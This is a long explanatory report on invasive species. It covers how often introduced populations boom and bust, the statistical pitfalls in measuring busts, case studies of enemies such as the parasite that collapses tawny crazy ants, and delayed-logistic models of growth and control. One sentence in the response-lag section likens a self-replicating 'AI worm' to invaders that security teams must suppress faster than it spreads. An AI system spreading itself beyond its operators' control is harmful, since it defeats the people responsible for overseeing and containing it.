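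In generations, the range is much wider. A span of 50 to 300 years is 50 to 300 generations for a plant that lives for one year, but at most 15, and possibly fewer than three, for a tree that takes 20 years to produce seed. An insect that breeds five times a year would pass through 250 to 1,500 generations in the same time. Enemies with short lives therefore have many more chances to adapt to an invading tree than the tree has to adapt to them. But the number of generations limits how fast enemies build up only when they have to evolve. Fish can learn to eat a new seaweed within one generation, and an enemy that arrives from the native range may need no adaptation.

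## How often do invading populations crash?

Enemies can build up against an invader without its population falling, so their build-up doesn't show how often invading populations crash. Some ecologists think very few do, while one recent study of recolonising birds found a boom and bust in more than three-quarters of the populations it analysed. The answers differ partly because ecologists define a crash differently, and partly because the usual way of measuring crashes counts some ordinary fluctuations as crashes.

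### What the disagreement is about

Simberloff and Gibbons agreed with Williamson that busts are uncommon. They used a stricter criterion than most, considering only populations believed to have fallen by at least 90 per cent in less than 30 years. They concluded that "spontaneous population crashes are a minor phenomenon in invasion biology", though they regretted having few reliable long-term records.

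In their view, only a few species have collapsed spontaneously again and again, including the waterweed and, it seems, the giant African snail, *Achatina fulica*. Several other famous crashes may be low points in a cycle of booms and crashes. Some crashes that looked spontaneous probably happened because people had later introduced a competitor. A population at a low point is more likely to die out or never recover on a small island.

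Two textbooks give the opposite view. Davis (2009) called a decline after a period of dominance a "common dynamic", and Lockwood, Hoopes and Marchetti (2013) thought that booms and busts "may be quite common". Davis could be right, and so could Simberloff and Gibbons, because a decline could be a fall of 30 per cent or of 99 per cent.

Researchers in this field often define busts loosely. Strayer and colleagues searched for papers on booms and busts in non-native populations and found 56, of which 23 based the claim of a bust on a verbal description rather than a numerical criterion. Of the 29 that reported the size of the fall, nine gave a figure between 50 and 74 per cent, and ten gave one above 98 per cent.

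### The collapse of introduced birds

Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) estimated how often introduced bird populations crash, using the Christmas Bird Count, in which volunteers spend a day each winter recording every bird they see or hear within a circle 15 miles across. Dividing the number of birds by the hours of searching makes different years comparable. They began with 68 populations in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami. They excluded those that had not declined, those that hunters or managers had reduced, and those with less than ten years of counts, which left 44.

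They counted a population as collapsed if it fell by at least 90 per cent from its maximum within ten years and then stayed that low for at least three years. Of the 44 declining populations, 35 fell by 90 per cent at some point, 24 of them in less than ten years, and 16 of those also stayed low for long enough to count. Those 16 are 36 per cent of the declining populations, or 24 per cent of the original 68. The lower figure treats every population they set aside as one that did not collapse, including those they left out because of hunting or short records.

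In the 16 collapses, the average population fell by more than 99 per cent in about four years and stayed down for about seven. But four of the 16 later recovered to above the threshold, so they crashed without the sustained fall that defines a bust. Others may never have had a boom. The 16 include the yellow-faced grassquit in Hawaii, but even at its peak, observers found only 0.06 birds per hour of searching, or about one bird every 17 hours. The common myna, also in Hawaii, reached 135 per hour before it collapsed.

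Declining native birds in Hawaii showed a similar pattern. Aagaard and Lockwood compared their results with an analysis of 12 such species, and three (25 per cent) had collapsed by the same definition, against ten of the 28 declining introduced populations there (36 per cent). With so few populations, the difference could easily be chance. Some of the introduced birds may therefore have collapsed for reasons unrelated to being introduced.

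### How fluctuations can look like busts

Most ecologists who measure a bust calculate how far the population fell from its highest count. Suppose a population averages 100 animals and has no long-term trend, but its counts vary from year to year with the weather and counting errors. Over ten years the counts are 80, 125, 65, 80, 150, 95, 130, 55, 110 and 110. The average is 100 in both the first five years and the last five. But the highest count is 150, in year 5, and the lowest count after it is 55, in year 8. That is a fall of 63 per cent from the peak, as large as some of the busts in the published papers.

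The error arises because the method picks out the most extreme years. The highest count usually comes from a year when conditions were good and the observers also happened to find a lot of animals. Most later counts will be lower even if nothing has changed, and the method compares the peak with the lowest of them. Averaging each count over three neighbouring years reduces the error, but the fall from the highest value to the lowest later one is still 27 per cent.

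Strayer and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations with known histories. Some lost half their numbers from year 10, and others grew to a steady level. The researchers varied the length of the record and the noise in the data, which ranged from 10 to 100 per cent of the mean. The method often found busts in populations that had none, and overestimated the size of the real ones. It was accurate only when the noise was low, the record long and the real decline severe. They concluded that some published busts are probably exaggerated or not real at all.

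Aagaard and Lockwood's rule is less vulnerable to this, since chance is much less likely to produce a 90 per cent fall that lasts three years than a single bad count. They also simulated a very large number of possible histories for each population to allow for counting errors, and 13 of the 16 collapses appeared in every simulation. But they still measured each fall from the maximum of its own simulated history, so some bias may remain for scarce birds whose numbers vary a lot.

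### Better tests

One alternative is to look for a lasting change in the average count. Climate researchers developed methods for this, called regime-shift detection, and ecologists have adopted them. The test calculates the average of the counts so far, then checks whether the next several years are too far above or below it to be chance. If so, it starts a new regime with its own average. A boom and bust should appear as an upward shift followed by a downward one.

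In simulations by Strayer and colleagues, the test rarely detected busts in steady populations. When a population lost half its numbers from year 10, the test usually placed the downward shift in year 14 or 15. Like the older method, it worked less well for small busts, noisy data and short records.

A second approach starts with a model of how the population would be expected to grow without a bust. For a new invader, this might be a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The researcher fits this curve to the counts, then fits a version that includes a later fall, and checks whether the second fits enough better to justify the added complexity. The second version also gives an estimate of when the bust happened and how large it was, but estimating so many quantities requires a long record. In 2017, Strayer and colleagues knew of nobody who had used this approach on ecological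 busts, although archaeologists had done something similar with the populations of early European farmers.

For short records, a researcher can compare the early years with the late ones:

B = (early average − late average) / early average

B is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the population has died out. Shuffling the years at random many times shows how often chance alone would give a value as large. Comparing the two halves of the ten counts above gives a B of 0. But starting at the peak in year 5 and comparing the first three years from there with the last three gives 0.27. Choosing the starting point from the data therefore brings back the original bias.

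### What the larger surveys found

Researchers have since counted busts, or looked for declines, in several large sets of records. Their results depend heavily on the definition.

The highest figure for an introduced species comes from the American signal crayfish in Sweden. Sandström, Andersson and colleagues (2014), in *Population collapses in introduced non-indigenous crayfish*, found that 18 of 44 lake populations (41 per cent) had collapsed, based on records that start in the early 1960s. They used regime-shift detection, so bias from measuring against a single peak is less of a concern, but the records were only partly quantitative.

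The evidence on zebra mussels and the closely related quagga mussels is quite different. Strayer, Adamovich and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term population dynamics of dreissenid mussels*, assembled 67 data sets from lakes and rivers in Europe and North America, each spanning more than ten years. Populations grew rapidly in the first year or two, but there was little evidence of long-term decline in the two species combined, although many people had said that these mussels decline after their first outbreak. Zebra mussels alone usually did decline, often quickly, once quagga mussels arrived, so the same lake can count as a bust for one species but not for the mussels as a group. Many of the data sets had counts for only three to ten of the years they covered, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected.

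*Eruptive dynamics are common in managed mammal populations* (Duncan, Dexter and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when populations escape an enemy, though not in new invaders. It analysed 169 Australian populations of 20 mammal species after fox predation was reduced. Over periods of 7.6 to 29 years, 44 of them (26 per cent) rose exponentially to a peak and then declined. Large, slow-breeding species took longer to reach the peak, so a record of a given length is more likely to miss their declines.

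*Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* (Oro and Tirabassi, 2026) analyses 40 years of counts of 47 waterbird species in 53 Spanish wetlands. These were native birds returning to wetlands that had recently gained protection, so the study shows how often booms and busts occur without a non-native species. Oro and Tirabassi applied regime-shift detection to the 102 records with enough birds and classified 62 per cent as a single boom and bust and 15 per cent as several.

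Their definition required only that the average rise and later fall by an amount the test could detect. A population that grew from 10 pairs to 100 and then settled at 90 could qualify. So they also counted cases they called canonical, which started from fewer than 10 pairs a year on average, reached a peak averaging more than 50, and ended at less than half the peak. Only 13 of the 102 records (13 per cent) met this standard, compared with 77 per cent under the looser definition. The records are also not fully independent, because in some wetlands many species rose and fell together.

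In the other study, *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon*, Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2024) used a database of freshwater invertebrates from rivers in 22 European countries, covering 1968 to 2020. They tested 228 abundance trends for six non-native species, including the zebra mussel and the New Zealand mud snail. Twelve trends were significantly upward, eight were significantly downward, and the other 208 were not significant.

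More than eight populations may have had a bust, because the test only detects whether later counts tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones. A population that goes from 10 to 50 to 100, then back to 50 and 10, has as many rises as falls and therefore no trend. The result does show that few of these populations were declining steadily. Trends within a species could also vary by country. The mud snail was increasing in France and Hungary but decreasing in Denmark.

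### Which populations get counted

These figures come only from populations that someone chose to count for long enough to see a fall, and long records are scarce. Strayer and colleagues could find the length of the study for 54 papers on possible busts. Of these, 22 covered ten years or less and only 11 covered more than 40. A short record may end before a real bust begins, and recent busts are likely to be missing because nobody can confirm a bust until several years after it happens.

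Records may also start too late to show a crash. The mud snail was in Britain by 1852, but the British counts that Haubrock and colleagues used began in 1994. The zebra mussel was in Germany by 1824, but the German counts began in 1972. If either species had an early boom and bust, it was over long before these counts began.

Other invaders have not yet had their boom. *The impacts of biological invasions*, a recent review, cites an analysis of 197 non-native plants that took between 3 and 140 years to become markedly invasive. Counting species that have not yet boomed makes busts look rarer than they are among populations that have.

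Published cases, on the other hand, overstate how often crashes occur, because an ecologist is more likely to write a paper about a spectacular crash than about a population that stayed at a high level. They also come disproportionately from certain places and kinds of species. Most of Williamson's examples were from islands, where busts may be more frequent because resources run out sooner and animals have nowhere to go. In Aagaard and Lockwood's sample, 14 of the 34 declining island populations collapsed, compared with two of the ten in Los Angeles and Miami. Their statistical model found no clear effect of location, but they had too few sites to test it properly.

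von Schmalensee, Jarić and colleagues (2017), in *Can we trust that they will bust?*, tried to estimate the rate from the literature. They found the same total of 56 papers describing a possible boom and bust, set it against the thousands of established invasive populations in the world, and concluded that the pattern "appears to be rather rare". The comparison would be informative if ecologists had monitored those thousands of populations for decades and would have reported any bust. For most of them nobody has a suitable record, so the lack of a paper is weak evidence that no bust occurred.

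### The best estimate

A reasonable estimate is that about one in four animal populations that have become abundant and been counted for a few decades fall sharply, with a range from roughly one in ten to two in five. The waterbirds give the low end, the crayfish the high end, and the Australian mammals and the full sample of 68 introduced birds are near the middle. This estimate is a judgement rather than a pooled average, because the studies define a crash differently and two of them did not cover newly introduced species.

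A lasting fall is less likely. Leaving out the four bird populations that recovered reduces the figure for the 68 from 24 to 18 per cent. A lasting fall is probably less likely still across a species' whole introduced range, because its populations do not all fall together. For example, the chestnut mannikin, a small finch-like bird, collapsed in Puerto Rico but not in Hawaii.

The chance of a crash could be higher over a longer period, since most of the records cover less than 50 years. The estimate of one in four may not apply to plants, because none of these surveys includes them and their enemies seem to take 50 to 300 years to build up.

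## When a population crashes, are enemies the cause?

Perhaps one in four of the animal populations that ecologists have counted for decades fall sharply, but the counts alone can't show why. Ecologists blame enemies more often than anything else, usually without proof. Strayer and colleagues checked how 56 papers on booms and busts explained the fall. In 35, the researchers only suggested a cause, in five they gave none, and in 16 (29 per cent) they demonstrated one. Researchers who attributed the bust to deliberate control were the most likely to have documented the cause, which makes sense because people generally know when they have trapped or poisoned an invader.

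### The tawny crazy ant

The best evidence that an enemy can destroy an established invader comes from the tawny crazy ant, *Nylanderia fulva*, a South American species that has spread through Texas and the south-eastern United States. Workers from neighbouring nests don't fight but share food and move between nests, so an infestation several kilometres across works as one colony, which biologists call a supercolony. Where the ants are densest, their trails run several centimetres wide up most tree trunks, and most native ant species quickly disappear.

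These populations had a history of collapsing for no known reason. Many of the dense populations in Colombia have vanished. On St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, observers found no ants in places that had been full of them 11 years earlier. In 2015 biologists described a parasite, *Myrmecomorba nylanderiae*, in ants from Texas, Florida and St Croix. It is a microsporidian, a spore-forming relative of fungi that lives inside its host's cells. Infected workers pass it to larvae, which seem to be the only stage that can catch it.

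In *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022) followed 15 local populations over nine years, trapping ants each autumn and testing them for the parasite. Eight populations were uninfected at the start, and six of those later acquired the parasite without apparent human help. From one autumn to the next, the typical infected population fell by 86 per cent. The typical uninfected population grew by 11 per cent, although individual ones swung widely in both directions. Of the 13 populations that had the parasite at some point, eight disappeared and two more became scarce. Collapse usually took four to seven years from the parasite's arrival.

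In field records like these, something else may have been weakening the ants and making them easier to infect. To rule this out, the team introduced the parasite to two more populations. According to UT News' *Invading Hordes of Crazy Ants May Have Finally Met Their Kryptonite*, the first introduction followed a 2016 call from Estero Llano Grande State Park in southern Texas, which was losing its insects, snakes, lizards and birds to the ants. The researchers put boxes of infected ants near the local nests and placed hot dogs around the exits so that the two groups would mingle. At the second site, in Austin, they released infected ants onto foraging trails.

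At both sites the infection peaked in about 200 days. The ant population halved in 328 days in the park and 464 days in Austin, and the ants were gone after 2.6 and 2.0 years respectively. Over a similar period, the uninfected populations the team monitored elsewhere showed no overall decline, and none became scarce.

The experiment had only two sites, and the park was included because its staff had asked for help. Some ants trapped there before the release also turned out to have light infections, so the parasite may already have been spreading. Austin is the cleaner test because the team had sampled 106 nests there on 28 occasions over three years without finding the parasite.

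LeBrun and colleagues also worked out how the parasite probably kills a colony. Tawny crazy ants raise almost no young between September and April, so the workers alive in autumn have to last until spring. In the laboratory, infected groups of ants shrank to a quarter of their size in a median of 84 days, compared with 207 days for uninfected groups. Infected groups collected in autumn and winter took 68 days. In the wild, infected colonies would reach spring with too few workers to rear the next generation.

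The field counts fit this. The typical infected population shrank about 60-fold between autumn and spring, then grew 8.6-fold over the summer. That left it at about a seventh of its original size after a year, matching the 86 per cent fall in the autumn counts. Because the damage depends on a winter gap in breeding, LeBrun and colleagues expect the outcome of such diseases to vary with climate.

Diseases rarely wipe out their hosts. As infected animals die, the survivors normally have fewer contacts, so the disease spreads more slowly and the population can recover. In the crazy ants, the parasite had reached nearly every nest before numbers fell noticeably. LeBrun and colleagues attribute this to dense populations of genetically similar ants whose nests are all connected. The same features let the ants dominate a landscape.

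Nobody knows whether the parasite followed the ant from its native range or switched to it from another host in the invaded range. Biologists have no record of the parasite in the ant's native range. Edward LeBrun told the American radio programme Science Friday that his team had tested native ants living alongside infected crazy ants and found none with the disease.

### Japanese stiltgrass

There is good evidence that fungal disease harms Japanese stiltgrass, *Microstegium vimineum*, but weaker evidence that it makes populations decline. This annual grass arrived in the United States from Asia by accident in the early 1900s and now forms dense stands in more than 25 states. It seems to have gone without serious disease for most of a century. Lane, Kendig and colleagues (2023) note in *Fungicide-Mediated Shifts in the Foliar Fungal Community of an Invasive Grass* that nobody reported a fungal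 pathogen on it in the United States until 2001. Researchers began isolating several species of *Bipolaris*, a genus of fungi that cause leaf spots, from the grass in 2009, and later surveys found epidemics across the eastern states.

*Emergence and accumulation of novel pathogens suppress an invasive species* (2016) reports a survey of the disease and an experiment. Goss, Kendig and colleagues (2020), from the same research group, give more detail in their review, *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations*. The survey covered more than 80 sites in 18 states, and the best predictor of whether a population had the disease was how long the grass had been there. In the experiment, researchers treated some of the grass at sites in Indiana and West Virginia with fungicide. The treated grass produced significantly more biomass and seed, so the disease reduces growth and reproduction in the field.

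But a fungicide can affect more than the disease it targets. Lane and colleagues planted stiltgrass in 60 plots in an Indiana wildlife refuge and sprayed half with fungicide every four weeks and half with water. By late August, the treated leaves had a more diverse community of fungi, apparently because the fungicide had suppressed a few dominant species. Because the epidemic was natural, the researchers also had no untreated plots that were free of disease. Some of the benefit in trials like this could therefore come from changes in other fungi.

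Better growth in treated plots still doesn't show that disease makes populations shrink. *Non-native Microstegium vimineum populations collapse with fungal leaf spot disease outbreak* (2020) provides the closest evidence. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers recorded stiltgrass expanding widely in North Carolina and Georgia, and in 2011 they noticed leaf spots on several of the populations. When they returned in 2019, the grass had contracted. It had contracted most, and produced the least seed, where the disease was most extensive, and native plants appeared to be filling the gaps. We would expect this pattern if enemies caused the bust, but the researchers did not manipulate the disease. Something else, such as a change in shade or moisture, could have both weakened the grass and favoured the fungus.

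Goss and colleagues are cautious about whether the disease will suppress stiltgrass in the long run, and they know of few cases in which pathogens keep an invasive plant in check. They point out that epidemics can devastate crops, but wild plants are different. Invasive plants have often been introduced several times, so they have a variety of resistance genes. They grow in scattered patches, some of which the disease may miss. Many species also leave dormant seeds in the soil, which can restore a population after a bad year. The crazy ants had hardly any of this protection, so their collapse may be a poor guide to how disease affects plants.

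The disease could even help stiltgrass, because the fungi can infect nearby native plants. Goss and colleagues raise the possibility that the fungi harm native populations more than stiltgrass. Horseweed also gathers local pathogens in the soil around its roots. According to the Journal of Ecology Blog, the researchers don't yet know how horseweed avoids succumbing to these pathogens, or whether the pathogens hold back its competitors.

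### Argentine ants in New Zealand

Researchers disagree about the size of the collapse in Argentine ants, *Linepithema humile*, as well as its cause. Meghan Cooling and colleagues studied 150 New Zealand sites with records of the ant and reported in 2012 that 40 per cent of the populations had disappeared. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* quotes their description of the remaining populations. Many had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two nests in a very small area. Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, puts the average survival time of a population at 14.1 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.9 to 15.3. Populations lasted only a few years longer in warmer and drier places.

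In Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on*, Dr Ward, a scientist at the New Zealand institute, objected that current survey methods have only a 50 to 60 per cent chance of finding the ants. If that applied to Cooling's survey, the researchers would have missed the ants at 40 to 50 per cent of the sites even if every population had survived. Ward added that householders and pest control companies had probably removed some of the populations that did disappear.

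But imperfect searching doesn't explain why so many of the populations that the team did find had shrunk. Cooling also found that ant communities at formerly invaded sites in Auckland were indistinguishable from those at sites that Argentine ants had never invaded, which would be surprising if large numbers of Argentine ants were still there. Some of the collapse is probably real, but the 40 per cent figure may be too high, and pest control could have caused part of the decline.

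Cooling and colleagues did not know why the Argentine ant populations had collapsed. Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand* reports that they suspected a pathogen such as a virus, because the ants are genetically very similar and so more likely to share a weakness. The crazy ant results make this more plausible, since Argentine ants also form supercolonies, but that is only an argument from analogy.

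*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* proposes instead that the ants ate too much of their prey. Argentine ants at the front of an invasion eat mostly other animals. The longer they occupy a place, the lower they feed in the food chain, eventually well below their level in their native range. This is evidence that their prey becomes scarce, but it doesn't show that the shortage was severe enough to kill whole populations.

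Ecologists have recorded steep declines in nearly all the major invasive ants. They have suggested diseases, changes in food and the ants' own breeding systems as causes, and more than one may be involved. Invasive ants often compete poorly when they are scarce, so a population that loses workers for any reason may get less food, defend its nests less well and lose still more workers. In that case, the initial cause need not be strong enough to wipe out the population by itself.

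### Zebra mussels in the Hudson River

Enemies can also kill nearly all of an invader's adults every year without causing a bust. In the first 20 years after zebra mussels invaded the Hudson, their annual mortality rose from 46 per cent to more than 99 per cent, partly because blue crabs, a native predator, were eating more of them. The population didn't fall because, according to Strayer and colleagues, enough young mussels joined it each year to replace the dead.

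Suppose a stretch of river holds 100 mussels. If 46 die in a year, 46 young must settle to keep the number level, and if 99 die, 99 must settle. In the second case, annual survival is 1 per cent instead of 54 per cent, but the population needs only about twice as many recruits. An animal that produces far more young than the river has room for may be able to supply them. Whether a given level of enemy attack reduces a population therefore depends on how much spare capacity for growth the invader has.

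The crabs may still have reduced the harm. When 99 per cent of mussels die each year, nearly all the living ones are young and small. Heavier predation could therefore help explain why the mussels' effect on zooplankton faded even though their numbers held up.

### Other causes of a bust

Quagga mussels have often caused zebra mussel populations to crash. They are slower to reach new waters but are usually the stronger competitor. In much of the Great Lakes, this over-invasion vastly increased the total number of mussels and their effect on the lakes. Some ecologists have suggested that species which spread easily tend to be weaker competitors. If so, over-invasion should be common wherever new species keep arriving, because the first to arrive would also be the easiest to displace.

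An invader can also spoil its own habitat. In a 16-year sequence of smooth cordgrass, *Spartina alterniflora*, in the Yangtze estuary, the grass grew for about five years and then declined. It had trapped so much sediment that the tide covered it for less time, and dead stems had built up among the living ones. Some invading earthworms in north-eastern North America seem to boom while they eat the accumulated leaf litter on the forest floor, then decline when it is gone. In Iceland, the Nootka lupin enriches the soil with nitrogen, after which cow parsley, another introduced plant, may replace it.

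Changes in soil are especially easy to confuse with the effects of enemies, because a plant that grows badly in soil it has occupied may be suffering from altered chemistry, harmful microbes or both. Strayer and colleagues warn that researchers can't always separate the two causes.

A population can crash just because it responds to crowding too late. It grows past the number its habitat can support, then falls, in extreme cases to extinction. Strayer and colleagues suggest that introduced species may be particularly prone to this when few enemies hold back their growth. Enemy release could then contribute to both the boom and the bust, even if no enemies return.

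Low genetic variety may also take time to cause problems, because a population may do well until it meets a new disease or an extreme season. Researchers in Australia believed that low variety and reproduction by seeds that are copies of the mother plant contributed to the decline of an invasive blackberry, *Rubus anglocandicans*. But some invaders with almost no genetic variety have been very successful. Low variety may also combine with the effects of enemies, as it probably did in the crazy ants, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

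Some busts are only local. Many introduced plants flourish on ground that fire, flood or ploughing has recently cleared, then give way to later arrivals as the vegetation recovers, a process called ecological succession. An ecologist who watches one abandoned field for 20 years will see a boom and bust, but the species may be as common as ever across the wider landscape because there is always newly disturbed ground elsewhere.

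Finally, people cause many busts, sometimes without meaning to. Strayer and colleagues cite signal crayfish, which people catch to eat, as an invader that harvesting has depleted. Such a bust generally lasts only as long as the harvest, and it isn't evidence that the invader would have declined if left alone. Harvesting also isn't certain to cause a bust, and it had not done so after 15 years in the invasive lake trout of Yellowstone Lake.

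### Evidence that would identify enemies as the cause

Because so many processes produce the same curve, the shape of a bust is very weak evidence of its cause. Strayer and colleagues recommend using other evidence, including experiments and data on the invader's birth and death rates, its predators' diets and its environment. Several causes often act at once, so a good study also has to estimate how much each contributed.

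Timing is a useful first check. If the enemy became common only after the invader had begun to decline, it can't have started the decline. LeBrun and colleagues could check the timing because they had been trapping ants at some sites since before anyone knew of the parasite, and had kept the catches in alcohol. They tested the old samples to find out when the infection arrived. Nobody was testing British waterweed for disease when it declined in the nineteenth century, so it is much harder to tell whether disease was responsible.

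Comparison with populations that lack the enemy is just as important. If they fall in the same years, a harsh winter or a regional change in food is a better explanation. They should also resemble the affected populations in density and age, since a dense, old population may be both more likely to catch a disease and closer to exhausting its resources.

The most direct test is to add the enemy to some populations, or remove it from others, and follow each whole population long enough for it to collapse or recover. For stiltgrass, researchers would treat large stands with fungicide for several years and see whether they keep spreading while untreated stands retreat. For predators, Strayer and colleagues suggest repeating experiments that use cages to keep predators out, which would show whether predation is becoming more severe. But a cage experiment in the Hudson would show only that crabs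 kill mussels, and researchers would still have to measure how many young mussels settle in the river as a whole.

Such experiments are often difficult because releasing or protecting a harmful species on a large scale may be unethical or illegal. Researchers can more easily expose an invader that people already want to get rid of to a new enemy, provided the enemy is unlikely to harm native species.

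## How does the delay before enemies act set the size of the boom?

Even when enemies end a boom, they act only after a delay, and the invader keeps multiplying until then. A short equation shows how much the delay matters and how strong the enemies must be once they act.

### How strong the enemies have to be

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

N is the number of invaders, and dN/dt is how fast that number is changing. As in Sheppard and colleagues' model, r is the invader's growth rate when it is scarce, and K is the largest number the environment can support. In the last term, h is the death rate that enemies add.

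When invaders are scarce, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly its full rate. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Enemies kill invaders at a rate of hN, so they remove the same share of the population whatever its size.

Fisheries scientists use the same equation for fish stocks, and the lecture notes *Constant effort harvesting model* work through it. The population stops changing when growth exactly replaces the invaders that enemies kill:

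rN(1 − N/K) = hN

One solution is that N is zero. Otherwise we can divide both sides by N and rearrange:

N = K(1 − h/r)

If h is below r, a population below this level grows and one above it shrinks, so the invader settles there. For example, if h is half of r, it settles at half of K. If h exceeds r, the formula gives a negative number. Even a sparse population growing at its full rate then loses more than it gains, so the invader declines to zero.

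Suppose an invader doubles every year when it has room, and its carrying capacity, K, is one million. A population growing at rate r doubles in 0.69/r years, so r is 0.69 per year. Enemies that add a death rate of 0.35 per year leave about 500,000 invaders, and a death rate of 0.62 leaves about 100,000. Above 0.69 the invader disappears. To eliminate an invader, enemies must kill fast enough to halve a non-breeding population in less time than the invader takes to double when it has room.

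The number of invaders killed each year is a poor measure of how well enemies control the invasion. Enemies kill the most, about 173,000 a year, when h is half of r, and the population then stays at 500,000 indefinitely. When h is nine-tenths of r, they kill only about 62,000 a year, because far fewer invaders are left.

Wildlife managers use the same threshold. *Eradication of Australias vertebrate pests* (2020) lists as its first essential criterion that people must remove a pest faster than it can increase, at every population density. *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals* (Hone, Duncan and Forsyth) uses a species' maximum growth rate to estimate what proportion people must remove each year to stop its population growing. This is about 65 per cent for foxes in Australia and about 97 per cent for house mice. Conservationists worry about crossing the threshold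 by accident, and *Age, growth, and intrinsic sensitivity of Endangered Spinetail Devil Ray* treats a ray's maximum growth rate as the level of fishing that would drive it extinct. An invader with a very high r can withstand enormous losses, as the zebra mussels in the Hudson did.

### How far the invader gets before they act

The response lag, L, is the time between the start of a spread and the moment countermeasures begin to reduce it. The doubling time, T, is the time a growing population takes to double. Before enemies act, the invader completes L/T doublings, so its population is roughly:

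founders × 2^(L/T)

With 100 founders that double every year, a lag of 10 years gives 102,400 invaders and a lag of 20 years gives about 105 million. These figures assume unlimited room. If the carrying capacity, K, is one million, growth slows as the habitat fills, and the logistic equation gives about 93,000 invaders after 10 years and 991,000 after 20. Once the population is close to K, further delay makes the boom longer but hardly any larger.

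The table shows what happens next in this example, depending on when the enemies begin and how strong they are.

| Death rate from enemies | Enemies begin after 10 years, at 93,000 invaders | Enemies begin after 20 years, at 991,000 invaders |
|---|---|---|
| h = half of r | Population keeps growing, to 500,000 | Population falls to 500,000 |
| h = 1.1 times r | Back to 100 invaders after another 89 years | Back to 100 invaders after another 98 years |
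| h = twice r | Back to 100 invaders after another 10 years | Back to 100 invaders after another 12 years |

In the top row, the same enemies produce a bust only if they start late. If they start after only 10 years, an observer would see the invader rise and level off, and might not notice the enemies' effect. In the other rows, enemies only slightly above the threshold take most of a century to undo ten years of growth.

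We can check the formula against a very different organism, the virus that causes Covid-19. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated that cases doubled about every three days early in the European epidemic, and that control measures typically took nine days to show an effect. Three doublings in that time should multiply cases by eight, and in Britain daily confirmed cases did rise about eight-fold in the nine days after the government first told people with symptoms to isolate. The full delay was longer, because the virus was already spreading before anyone acted.

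Pellis and colleagues argue that the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects in a population with no immunity, helps determine how aggressive the measures must be but not how soon they must start. To judge how soon, they recommend using the doubling time and the delay. The doubling time is also easier to measure, because missing a constant share of cases doesn't change how fast the count grows.

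For any replicator, meaning anything whose copies can also copy themselves, two things therefore matter most: the ratio L/T, and whether h can exceed r. A plant that doubles every five years and meets no enemies for 50 years completes ten doublings, and so does a virus that doubles every three days and spreads unchecked for a month. Each multiplies about 1,000-fold if it has room. The same two things would matter for an AI worm, with security teams and their tools supplying h. Faster growth makes control harder because it shortens T and raises the death rate that enemies must exceed.

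### Why late feedback causes overshoots

In these examples the delay happens once, and the enemies then kill at a steady rate. In many populations the delay is permanent, because whatever limits growth depends on how crowded the population was some time ago. A water flea's clutch size, for example, depends on how much food there was when the eggs were forming. By the time they hatch, other young may have taken that food. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson put such a delay into the growth equation:

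dN/dt = rN(t)[1 − N(t − τ)/K]

Here τ is the delay, and N(t − τ) is the population τ years earlier. When the population reaches K, it keeps growing for another τ years because the limit on growth still reflects the smaller population of τ years ago. During that time it can at most double every T years, so its peak cannot exceed K × 2^(τ/T). The limit then reflects the overcrowding, and the population falls. When it falls back to K, it keeps falling for another τ years because the limit still reflects the larger earlier population.

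*Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) reviews the mathematics of this equation. The outcome depends only on rτ, which is 0.69 times the delay measured in doubling times. If the delay is shorter than about half a doubling time, the population rises smoothly to K. Between about 0.5 and 2.3 doubling times, it overshoots K and then settles after smaller and smaller swings. With longer delays, the swings never die out, and they grow steeply as the delay lengthens. The peak is about 2.6 times the trough at a delay of 2.3 doubling times, 42 times at three, and 2,900 times at 3.6. The population in the equation never reaches zero, but a real population that peaked at 2,000 animals and then fell 2,900-fold would be extinct, because less than one animal would be left.

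The standard ecological treatment is a 1974 paper by Robert May and three co-workers. They compared the delay with the return time, the time a population takes to recover from a small disturbance. As Strayer and colleagues summarise it, a population approaches its limit smoothly when the return time is long compared with the delay, but oscillates or even crashes to extinction when the return time is short. Fast-growing populations have short return times, so newcomers with few enemies may be prone to such crashes.

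Species whose generations don't overlap, such as many insects, have a built-in delay of one generation. May (1975), in *Biological Populations Obeying Difference Equations*, analysed a simple equation for them. The population settles to a steady size if it multiplies less than about 7.4-fold per generation when rare. Above that it cycles, and above about 15-fold it fluctuates chaotically. At 27-fold growth, the highest counts can be nearly 800 times the lowest. Repeated large booms and busts can therefore occur without any change in the invader's enemies or environment.

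Delay doesn't always have this effect. Ruan also considers a population with one immediate and one delayed limit on its growth. If the immediate limit is at least as strong as the delayed one, the population settles however long the delay is. It also cannot grow past twice its final level, because the immediate limit alone would stop its growth by then. So weak enemies that act from the start can prevent much of the damage that stronger but later ones would allow.

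Reindeer on St George Island, off Alaska, show how delay can combine with other causes. The US government released 15 there in 1911. With no predators, the herd reached 222 within 11 years, then declined unevenly. Watt, Jovanoski and colleagues, in *Application of a delayed logistic equation to a reindeer population*, fitted two models to the counts. In both, the carrying capacity, K, shrank as the animals ate the island's slow-growing lichen. The model without a delay gave a peak of only 156 animals and did not reproduce the later swings. The model with a delay gave a peak of 196 and reproduced the swings. Its best-fitting delay was 2.06 years, close to the time a female needs for pregnancy and maturation combined. Loss of food explains the long decline, and the delay helps explain the height of the peak and the later swings.

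### What the model leaves out

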